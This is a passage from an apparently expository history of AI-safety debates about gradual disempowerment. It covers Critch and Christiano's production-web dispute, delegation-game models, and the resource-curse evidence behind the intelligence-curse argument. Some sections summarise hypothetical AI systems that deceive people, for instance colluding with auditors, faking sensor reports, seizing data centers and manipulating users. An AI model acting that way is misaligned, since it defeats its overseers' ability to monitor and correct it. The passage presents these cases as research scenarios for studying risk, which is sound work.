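To explain the early advantage, Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency and power develops within A. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The group's automated companies make A more productive until it threatens B, and by then A's leaders can't control the group. B lets a similar group grow to keep up. Eventually even the people in these groups lose control, through carelessness or by choice.

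In this example, the AI systems are aligned with their users, but the users don't care whether humanity survives. This example is closer than the production web to the later idea of gradual disempowerment. Critch's post had also cited a related case from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in which a man named Bob gets a great business and AI gets the future. Grace argued that this outcome required both a selfish Bob and a misaligned AI.

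Christiano asked why the power seekers would beat people who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. He could think of a few possible advantages. The power seekers might be willing to use misaligned AI, but Critch had ruled that out. They might save more, but Christiano had just argued that this hardly mattered. Wei Dai had suggested a third, that people with the same values might work together more easily than people with different ones.

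Critch thought Dai's suggestion came close to what he meant. People in B who want more influence often find it easiest to invest in the power seekers or copy them. This gives the power seekers more resources, and they can cooperate well because they all want the same simple thing. Christiano agreed that the power seekers would have an advantage once everyone was copying them, but Critch still hadn't explained what made them worth copying.

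Christiano also argued that Critch's companies didn't behave like a group with a common goal. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. Competition would favor an American firm that sold its best ideas to Chinese firms over one that gave them away. A firm that wanted to benefit the United States should also sell them. He asked for one concrete example of the two widget industries cooperating so well that they overwhelmed both countries.

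Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. The parts of each company that were best at making such deals would then grow and take over the rest. Companies would select these parts for speed and simplicity, so the parts would be less concerned with human survival than the original company was. Each deal would look good for the company that made it, and nobody would have a reason to stop it. His argument explains how two companies might cooperate at the expense of their owners, but not why the owners couldn't use equally fast negotiators to protect themselves. He said he planned to write another post about the confusions in the thread.

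### Honest advisers and a few powerful governments

Carl Shulman focused on governments. A few countries produced much of the world's output, which he put at over $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. The United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China had one of more than $14 trillion. These countries regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

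Shulman argued that if alignment worked well enough to keep a government's AI from blatantly lying about a coming catastrophe, the AI would tell leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill them along with everyone else. It would also help them stop a domestic company, or that company's AI, from overthrowing the state. Internationally, only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war than climate change, because their own lives would be at stake.

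He named one important exception. Small firms or countries might use AI to match the great powers in weapons or AI capabilities before they could be stopped, and too many parties would then have to agree.

Shulman's argument is strong against the production web because the story ends with everyone dead, including the presidents and generals who could have stopped it. The argument is weaker against a slower process that leaves these leaders alive and rich, because an honest adviser might tell a president that voters will have less influence in thirty years, and the president might not mind. Leaders would have a reason to act if they expected to lose their own power too, but that danger would be less clear and less urgent than death.

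Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese leaders wouldn't race each other to the bottom, and gave his own estimates. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that during this century two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out without anyone intending it. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent. Both estimates were well below those he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers and governments were under pressure to regulate.

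Shulman gave no percentage, but he said that even with aligned advisers, the two countries "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, though they probably wouldn't. He agreed that competition mattered, since it was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he thought reasonably good alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He doubted that work on multi-agent learning would help much, because aligned systems could do it once they were smart enough. He thought the more important agreements were those people would have to make with each other earlier, while developing AI.

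In his interview on AXRP that December, Christiano guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the possibility that people succeed; if they failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100 percent. His number measures the expected loss of the future's value, while Critch's are chances of particular events, so comparing them doesn't show who was more worried. Critch's race to the bottom could also include failures that Christiano would call misalignment.

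### A war that nobody intended

Another commenter challenged Shulman with a variation on the "flash war" in Critch's post, in which a false alarm triggers automatic retaliation. In the commenter's version, leaders hand over military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are very good at strategy. The systems mostly try to help, but they don't understand bargaining between enemies well enough. They commit in advance to drastic retaliation and sincerely persuade their leaders that this is the safest policy. Something then triggers the retaliation. Either the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide that their best chance is to let the systems continue. Civilization collapses even though everyone tries to do the right thing for their own side.

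Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He wrote that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be "awful at forecasting that risk". Bargaining might still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but a well-calibrated adviser would have told the leaders how likely that was.

The commenter was less sure that leaders would know which systems to trust. Leaders might assume that an AI that was better than people at many other things was better at this too, and competition would discourage them from testing it properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders could judge these systems accurately, it might be because researchers had already studied cooperation between AI systems and built good tests for it.

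This is a better counterexample than the production web because the AI systems don't knowingly work against anyone. They lack competence, which Christiano had listed separately from alignment in 2019. The example shows that intent alignment alone can't guarantee survival. But the disaster is sudden and caused by bad judgment, so better forecasts would help prevent it. A slow loss of influence that people continue to permit despite accurate forecasts would be a different problem.

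### Christiano's version of the story

On April 7, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he had written a few months earlier. "Outer" alignment means giving an AI a training objective that captures what people want, although he warned that the term doesn't fit every way of building AI. The story begins with AI systems running factories and designing weapons that people can now judge only by their results. Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city still look good.

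As in Christiano's 2019 story, repairs work for a while. In this story, people penalize fraud discovered later and add more cameras and audits, and they become healthier, happier and better educated. But machines increasingly build and maintain the sensors, and people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Watchdog systems can produce frightening warnings on demand, so people stop paying attention to the warnings. Any country that shut everything down alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the systems seize the data centers and replace their records with images of good news, and people are dead or powerless.

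Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is somewhat harder and society handles AI more competently, but the outcome is still worse. He thought people would probably have more time to solve the problem than they do in the story.

Much of Christiano's story resembles the production web. In both, automated companies first make people richer, rivalry between states discourages anyone from stopping, and people find out too late that they can't understand what the machines are doing. Critch asked whether the failure belonged to individual machines or to the whole system. Christiano answered that every machine in his story was misaligned, and that the failure did not come from the way helpful machines interacted. Each machine searched for actions that people would later judge to be good, whether or not those actions gave people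 what they really wanted. He said an aligned watchdog would have explained honestly how the sensors might fail and what policies could prevent it.

Rohin Shah compared the two stories for his newsletter on alignment research and found them very similar. He thought both needed a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people greatly reduced either kind of failure. Critch agreed, which was a substantial concession because it meant that much better alignment could make the production web implausible even if companies still found it hard to cooperate.

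### What remained in dispute

Critch also accepted that the companies in his scenario were "misaligned" in Christiano's sense, although he would have called them imperfectly aligned. His original version of the production web is therefore not a clear case of people losing control despite intent alignment. Christiano said that intent alignment would prevent the production web but not every danger that AI might cause or worsen.

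They still disagreed about which research should come first. Critch argued that companies would work on alignment anyway. Christiano replied that few people were doing so yet, and that a field is hard to expand quickly in an emergency. He also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because customers and boards may be content with a misaligned system that looks good in every audit. Critch said he wanted newcomers to consider working on cooperation first, and wasn't asking people who already worked on alignment to stop. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but thought a person's own interests mattered more.

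They also disagreed about how reliable AI would have to be before companies used it. Critch expected companies to wait until a system benefited its owners, but not until it was safe for a world full of such systems. In Critch's story, companies adopt less aligned systems because those are more capable, and Christiano saw a tension between this and Critch's earlier claim that reliability decides when companies deploy AI. They left this unresolved, partly because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements covered much of the relevant information about companies' plans.

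The thread also didn't settle what happens when the people an aligned AI serves choose the dangerous course. In Shulman's argument, advisers can warn a government that wants to survive, and in Christiano's, an aligned firm will hand its profits to shareholders who ask for them. But in Critch's scenarios, boards hear the warning and go faster anyway, and the power seekers in his two cultures don't want to be stopped. Christiano doubted that such people would gain enough of an advantage to matter, and Critch never gave the concrete example Christiano had asked for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, returned to this exchange in 2025 when criticizing the paper "Gradual Disempowerment".

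## 2022 to 2024: conflicting intentions, institutions and formal models of delegation

In 2021, Christiano and Critch both wrote about what a board or group of shareholders "wants" as if it were a single thing. They also argued about whether faithful AI systems would manage to cooperate, but neither had a precise model of what happens when they don't. Other researchers worked on both problems over the next three years.

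### A principal with conflicting wishes

Jan Kulveit, later the lead author of "Gradual Disempowerment", started the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague in 2022. Its founding announcement is about "alignment interfaces", the boundaries between systems with different goals. For example, a ministry has one such boundary with its AI system and another with voters. In the announcement, the group criticizes researchers for studying one boundary at a time and assuming that the others hardly affect it.

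The following April, in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and Rose Hadshar pointed out that H, the AI's principal in definitions like Christiano's, often wants incompatible things. In their simple model, H consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure for turning the parts' wishes into actions. "What H wants" could then mean the result of that procedure, the wishes of the separate parts, or the result of a better procedure.

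Each reading leads to a different outcome. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to make you more productive at work, and it takes the request literally. Your friends, family and hobbies compete with work for your attention, so it gets you to stop caring about them. Another assistant acts on what the parts of you want rather than on what you request. When you ask it to book a holiday with your partner, it simulates years of your private reflection, concludes that you secretly want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the breakup. A third kind of system learns to imitate all of you, conflicts included, and then thinks faster than you can. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the result to depend on which parts happen to benefit most from the extra computing power.

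Christiano's definition rules out the first assistant, because an AI that knows you wouldn't want something and does it anyway isn't trying to do what you want. The holiday planner is harder to rule out. It could ask before booking, and human assistants deal with undecided employers every day. But it sincerely believes it is serving you, and Christiano had argued in 2019 that an aligned AI should sometimes go by what its user would conclude on reflection. Kulveit has recalled discussing this with Christiano years earlier and disagreeing. Kulveit thinks a process that keeps extending a person's reasoning from conflicting values could end up almost anywhere.

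Asking helps less when the principal is an institution, since the answer depends on who is asked. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Part of Microsoft probably enjoyed the attention, another part worried about bad publicity, and another cared only about shareholders. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a sensational story, which he got. They argue that nearly any behavior can count as aligned if nobody has specified how the AI should handle such conflicts, though they don't claim that Sydney was aligned.

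Some ways of handling conflicting wishes favor some over others. Critch had proved that a machine that serves several people efficiently, as judged by each person's own beliefs, must come to favor whoever best predicts what the machine observes. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". If each part of a person or institution has limited time to think, a part with complicated values has less time left for predictions, so it loses influence to parts with simpler values. In the ministry, the office that wants lower spending would have an advantage over officials who want claimants to feel respected.

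Kulveit and Hadshar question whether "aligned with H" has a definite meaning when H, the principal, has conflicting intentions, rather than simply assuming that AI is aligned. They also doubt that people can leave the problem to more powerful AI, because a system that could reliably resolve such conflicts would already need to be well aligned. But their examples don't show people losing influence over society, or establish how often a careful assistant would seriously misjudge what such a principal wants.

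### Two vehicles and two passengers

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what can go wrong when several principals each hand over their decisions to an AI agent, even if every principal knows exactly what it wants. In a delegation game, every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. Control fails when an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents work badly together. Either failure can result from differing preferences (a problem of alignment) or from agents that aren't competent enough (a problem of capability).

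In the paper's example, two self-driving vehicles each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). Each vehicle values the autobahn at 6 and the beachfront at 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces that value for each vehicle by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have different tastes. In each pair of numbers below, the first number is for the first vehicle or its passenger.

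| First vehicle | Second vehicle | Vehicles' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

If each vehicle pursues its own payoff, both take the autobahn, because it gives a vehicle a higher payoff whichever route the other takes. If the other takes the autobahn, a vehicle gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If the other takes the beachfront, it gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. When both take the autobahn, the passengers average 2.5, although they could have averaged 5.

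Better cooperation between these vehicles might not fix this. They do best by taking different roads, which gives them an average of 4 whichever one takes the autobahn. But if the first takes it, the passengers average only 3.

Better control would probably be enough. The first passenger never does worse by taking the beachfront, and the second never does worse by taking the autobahn, so vehicles that adopted their passengers' payoffs could reach the best outcome without negotiating. They might get stuck on each other's roads, but only because neither passenger would gain if one vehicle switched alone. The example therefore fits Christiano's side of the 2021 dispute better than Critch's.

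Sourbut and colleagues also prove, in Critch's favor, that in some games the principals lose almost everything they could have had, even though every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly competent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two pension funds each decide whether to keep enough skilled staff to overrule their AI systems. If both do, each fund's clients get 99. If only one does, its clients get 0 and the other fund's clients get 100. If neither does, all the clients get 1. Cutting the staff is better for a fund's clients whatever the other fund does, so each aligned system correctly advises it, and all the clients get 1 instead of 99.

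This is the same trap as in Alexander's polluted lake, with honest advisers added. It shows that single-single alignment can't guarantee a good outcome by itself, but not that real pension funds face such payoffs or that their systems couldn't arrange a binding agreement.

### How much the principals can lose

The paper measures each of the four ingredients on a scale with a maximum of 1. Individual alignment is 1 if an agent has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite preferences. Individual capability measures how well an agent does for itself, given what the others do. If its choices could earn it anything from 2 to 6 and it earns 5, its capability is 0.75. Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.

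Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond the worst Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. If competent agents would have an average payoff of 1 in that equilibrium and could average 99 by cooperating, a score of 0.5 means they average at least 50. The score is the same whether they reach that average through communication, norms, contracts or institutions.

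The main theorem limits the principals' loss, which is the gap between their best possible average payoff and the one they get. In slightly simplified notation,

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w₂ − w₀)] + R

The first term covers misalignment between agents and principals. There are n principals, sᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, IAᵢ is its agent's individual alignment, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. The part in square brackets covers the agents' mistakes and failures to cooperate. w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, w₁ is the worst average they might get given the mistakes they make, w₂ is the best average they could achieve, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R is a remainder that is zero if this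 conversion is the same for every pair, or if all the agents want the same thing.

In the pension fund example, the agents share their principals' payoffs and make no mistakes, which leaves only

loss ≤ (1 − CC)(99 − 1)

If the systems can't cooperate at all, the clients may lose 98. If the systems have a collective capability of 0.9, the clients can lose at most 9.8. Critch's advice to study bargaining and Christiano's advice to study alignment therefore apply to different terms of the same formula, and which term is larger depends on the situation.

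A second result is that conflict between the principals can limit how well they do on average, however good their AI is. The more their preferences differ, the further the best achievable average can fall below the ideal in which everyone gets their favorite outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that good outcomes generally require solving all four problems, and that solving them is enough. The paper qualifies the second claim. Perfectly faithful agents that cooperate perfectly are certain to reach an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing, but one principal could still get nearly everything if the agents give that principal's wishes more weight. Their cooperation produces the best average outcome for the principals only if the agents weigh everyone's interests in the right proportions. The theorem therefore allows for power concentration even when the AI systems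 work flawlessly.

Small errors can matter a lot too, as Critch had suspected in 2021. However small the agents' mistakes, there is some game in which perfect players would all get their favorite outcome, but slightly imperfect players can end up with almost the worst. In many other games, small mistakes do little harm.

The paper also tests its measures on randomly generated games. One experiment varies one measure at a time and holds the others at 0.9, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Random games may look nothing like an economy, though. The model also gives each principal exactly one agent and doesn't let principals act for themselves. Principals can't dismiss their agents either, so the model can't show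 them gradually losing the ability to do so.

### Harm without a culprit

Nobody in the pension fund example is clearly to blame for the result. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) made harms of this kind the first category in their classification of harms that AI could do to whole societies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had earlier written about AI as a relationship between humanity and its machines, treating each as a single unit. *TASRA* calls that view "not enough". It sorts harms by whether a unified group created the technology, whether the creators expected it to have a major impact or do harm, and whether they intended the harm. The six resulting types range from diffusion of responsibility to states using AI as a weapon.

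One of Critch and Russell's stories is about an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public information. Employers use it to avoid hiring anyone who is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate more unemployed people, and the resulting arrests make its later predictions less favorable to them. The algorithm can answer its users' questions without disobeying anyone, and a group of people still loses economic and legal power. Critch and Russell argue that all of humanity could become disempowered in a similar way.

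To show how, they retell Critch's production web with companies that no longer simply maximize production but pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. The ending is the same, so Christiano's objection about misaligned companies still applies. The story about arrests is the better example of harm from obedient systems, although the practice it describes harms only some people, and a government could stop it by enforcing a ban.

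Critch and Russell suggest regulating algorithms somewhat as the United States regulates food and drugs. Small amounts of lead in food can damage people's mental health over time, and a regulator can measure lead that individual customers wouldn't notice in any one meal.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Under the decisive hypothesis, a sudden, large event causes this, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, false information, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. No single disruption would have to threaten civilization, because a failure in one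 weakened system, such as a market, could spread to others.

Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't assume that AI is aligned. Some of the harms she describes could come from a system that does what its user wants, such as a cyberattack carried out for a criminal, and others from a system that fails its user, such as a leak of private data. She hopes the accumulative view can unite people who worry about extinction with people who worry about discrimination or privacy, since those last two harms could be early stages of the catastrophe the first group fears. She doesn't say how much damage society could absorb before a shock became irreversible, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions might never collapse, and the pension fund and the ministry could run smoothly for decades after people had lost control of them.

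### Critch's forecast in 2024

By October 2024, Critch thought humanity had about an 85 percent chance of dying out by 2050. He attributed 35 points of this to people losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, and the other 50 to a slower process he called industrial dehumanization. In this process, people keep control at first but then automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and eventually die from pollution, lack of resources or war. He expected most of this second danger to arise between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die in the decade after that. By his figures, if humanity survived the first danger, it would still have a 77 percent chance (50/65) of dying out from the second.

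In 2021 Critch had put the chance of a race to the bottom ending in extinction at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent or less. His new 50 percent is consistent with the old 10, which was only a minimum, and covers a slightly different set of events. His new 35 percent for losing control of an AI system is harder to reconcile with the old 3, although losing control need not mean that a single power takes over. The new forecast also covers about 25 years, while the old one covered the rest of the century. Critch had clearly become far more pessimistic, but because the forecasts differ in these ways, they don't show a fivefold rise in his estimate of the same event.

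The second danger can occur even if AI is obedient. Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he called successionism. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already felt this way. Their systems could be perfectly aligned with them and still help to build an economy that has no place for anyone else.

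His argument makes the power seekers of his 2021 example more concrete, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano's question about why they would win. If 90 percent or more of people want humanity to survive and have equally good AI, the rest would need an advantage to win. One commenter argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task would be getting them to agree that it was coming. AI could help with that, and there would be time to use it if the process took years. This is close to Shulman's argument about honest advisers.

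Critch proposed protecting industries that depend on people rather than machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and could lobby for humans as oil companies lobby for oil. He had founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. Another commenter asked how people could keep such political influence once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans would have to keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction.

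## 2024 and 2025: what people lose when states and firms no longer need their labor

Hanson's comfortable retirees live on their capital and rely on a state that protects their property. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, asked why a state would keep looking after people whose work it no longer needed. He argued that AI makes capital, by which he meant factories, data centers and software as well as money, increasingly able to replace human work. Governments might still give everyone a comfortable income, but he thought people would lose most of their power.

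He meant labor leverage, the bargaining power people have because firms and states need their work. When railway workers strike, the government has to negotiate because the trains have stopped. Generals can't stage a coup unless enough soldiers go along with it. Even a dictator who cares only about national strength has a reason to build schools, because educated people will make the country stronger in ten years.

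Intent alignment doesn't preserve this leverage. A hospital can replace more of its nurses with AI systems if it trusts them. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, but a robot army aligned with the government may obey them. Laine expected rulers to control AI forces more tightly than human ones, partly because they can write permissions into code. He was unsure whether this would make coups easier or harder.

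In the 2021 dispute, Christiano could always ask why a faithful machine would harm its owner. That objection does not apply to the argument about labor leverage, because most of the people who lose influence do not own the machines.

### Why a ruler spends money on citizens

Laine and Luke Drago developed the idea in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. Technology companies gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of this incentive to invest in people once AI can do their work.

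A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how this works for a state. Suppose a ruler taxes output at a rate t, and spending an amount c on a citizen raises output by ΔY. The spending pays for itself if

t × ΔY > c

If a ruler taxes output at 30 percent, and $100,000 of schooling adds $1 million to what a child will produce over her career, he gets back $300,000. He will pay for the schooling even if he cares only about money. Once machines produce nearly everything, the same schooling might add only $20,000, which brings in $6,000 in tax. Even a 100 percent tax wouldn't recover the cost. The ruler may be a thousand times richer and could easily afford the schooling, but he no longer has a financial reason to pay for it.

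Rulers also have other reasons, so a more realistic condition is

t × ΔY + v > c

where v is whatever else the ruler gains by helping the citizen, such as her vote, her willingness not to rebel, or the satisfaction of being kind. Democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, which shows that v can be large. But pensioners spent decades working, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. It isn't clear how large v would be if nobody had ever been needed.

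As rulers grow richer, they can support everyone else by giving away a smaller share of their wealth. Laine calculated that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take 24 years at the growth rate in Hanson's model. People might therefore live very well on gifts they have no way to demand.

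Drago and Laine expect competition to discourage countries from sharing the income from AI. A country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI. In their essay on the social contract, they argue that technology has shifted power before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron made it possible to arm far more men, and power spread more widely. Industrial states later needed skilled workers and inventors, which gave them a reason to provide schools and allow more freedom.

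These examples make it plausible that rulers treat people better when they need them, but they don't show how quickly a modern democracy would change. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change. They also consider whether AI might remove the competitive pressure by helping people coordinate, but think machines would probably replace workers first.

### What oil states suggest

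A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching whether other countries' revenues come to resemble those of oil states as AI companies pay a larger share of taxes.

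The best-known statistical test is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He rated each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with its oil exports five years earlier, as a share of the economy. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic the state had already been.

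Ross found that oil would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points if fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of its economy, as they were in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops didn't. This fits the argument about labor leverage, since farming needs many workers and most of the income from crops goes to private owners instead of the state.

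The estimated effect was also smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by 0.16 points. Ross noted that large discoveries did not seem to have harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

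Ross suggested several explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support or pay for more police. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Only the explanation about low taxes closely matches the fiscal model, and some specialists doubted it. Ross quoted John Waterbury's view that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

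A bigger problem with the design is that Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and Ross's adjustments may have missed some of them. Adding an indicator for the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60 percent, though the effect remained statistically significant. In a footnote, Ross reported that it was no longer significant when he used fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times. This method has trouble detecting slow changes over 27 years, but the result leaves open the possibility that oil states were undemocratic for other reasons.

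Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo investigated this possibility in 2011. Using historical data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and many of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also followed countries over time in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning, which found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

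Ross has continued to defend a version of the resource curse. His later review of the research, as summarized in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, which is easier to defend than the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. When Drago and Laine announced their series, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* said he didn't believe the standard story of the resource curse, and the evidence partly supports him.

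Even among dictatorships, the results vary widely. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. In the model, Oman's ruler had a large v. Drago and Laine don't expect the fear of revolt to protect people from an AI-powered state, because surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could defeat it.

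### Norway and the limits of the comparison

Norway is the most hopeful case. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and has one of the highest standards of living in the world. Laine's best-case scenario for a world without human work was a richer, more unequal Norway in which hardly anyone could rise through their own efforts.

Drago and Laine think few countries could copy Norway. By the time it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and an active press. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Many rich countries also have strong institutions today, so the comparison offers them some hope. But even Norway's arrangement needs continued political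 support. Ifri's *Norway's Energy Policy Dilemmas and Debates* warned after the September 2025 election that growing polarization threatened the country's long-standing consensus on using oil and gas money for welfare.

Norway's government still needs its citizens. Most Norwegian adults work, about 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country's nurses, soldiers and engineers could bring it to a halt by refusing to work. Norway's experience therefore suggests that a democracy can handle a huge windfall while its people have that leverage, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government no longer needed them.

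The other evidence has the same limit, because every oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its rulers. Even the worst of them depends on human labor more than a fully automated state would, so Haber and Menaldo's finding isn't very reassuring about AI, and we can't use Ross's to predict how bad things would get. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

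Oil may be worse than AI in another respect, because an oil state can count on its fields for decades, while an AI company can lose its income when a rival releases a better model. Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners who earn their money by working. If AI replaces workers everywhere, the owners of machines will have to sell mainly to governments and to one another.

### Would owners keep their power?

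If people can no longer live by working, they might live off what they own. Laine expected those who already owned a lot of capital to become more powerful than the rich are today. Money is currently an unreliable way to get results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to be hired. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and still overtook it.

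AI would remove this obstacle, since anyone who can pay for the computers could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as they like. Investors could fund hundreds of automated start-ups without looking for a human founder. Brilliance would no longer give a poor person an advantage, and the people who were rich when AI arrived would keep their position. Laine doubted that governments would redistribute the wealth of the rich, because most large reductions in inequality have followed wars, revolutions, pandemics or the collapse of states.

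In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarized a simple version of this argument. If everybody has equally good AI investment advisers, everybody's capital will grow at the same rate, so their shares of the total will stay the same.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that inequality would keep growing if machines no longer needed workers. As long as machines do need workers, building more machines makes each one less profitable, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. It also raises wages, so the rich can't pull ahead indefinitely just by saving. That limit disappears when machines can operate the other machines.

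Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would also rise to 0.75. In reality, the poorest half of Americans own only 1 percent of the public shares that households hold, and about half of their wealth is in real estate, which contributes little to producing computers or robots. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate. It could rise further, since the rich usually save more and earn higher returns. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

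Beren Millidge (2024) had argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people could start out owning all the capital and still lose control. He wrote the essay in May, and reposted it the following January in response to the debate over Laine's essay. He compared human owners to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government before the Industrial Revolution, but lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years. Millidge gave five reasons why human owners might lose power too.

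| Millidge's reason | What he expected | If every AI system serves its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Capital changes form | New assets outgrow old ones, as factories outgrew farmland | Some people still lose to others |
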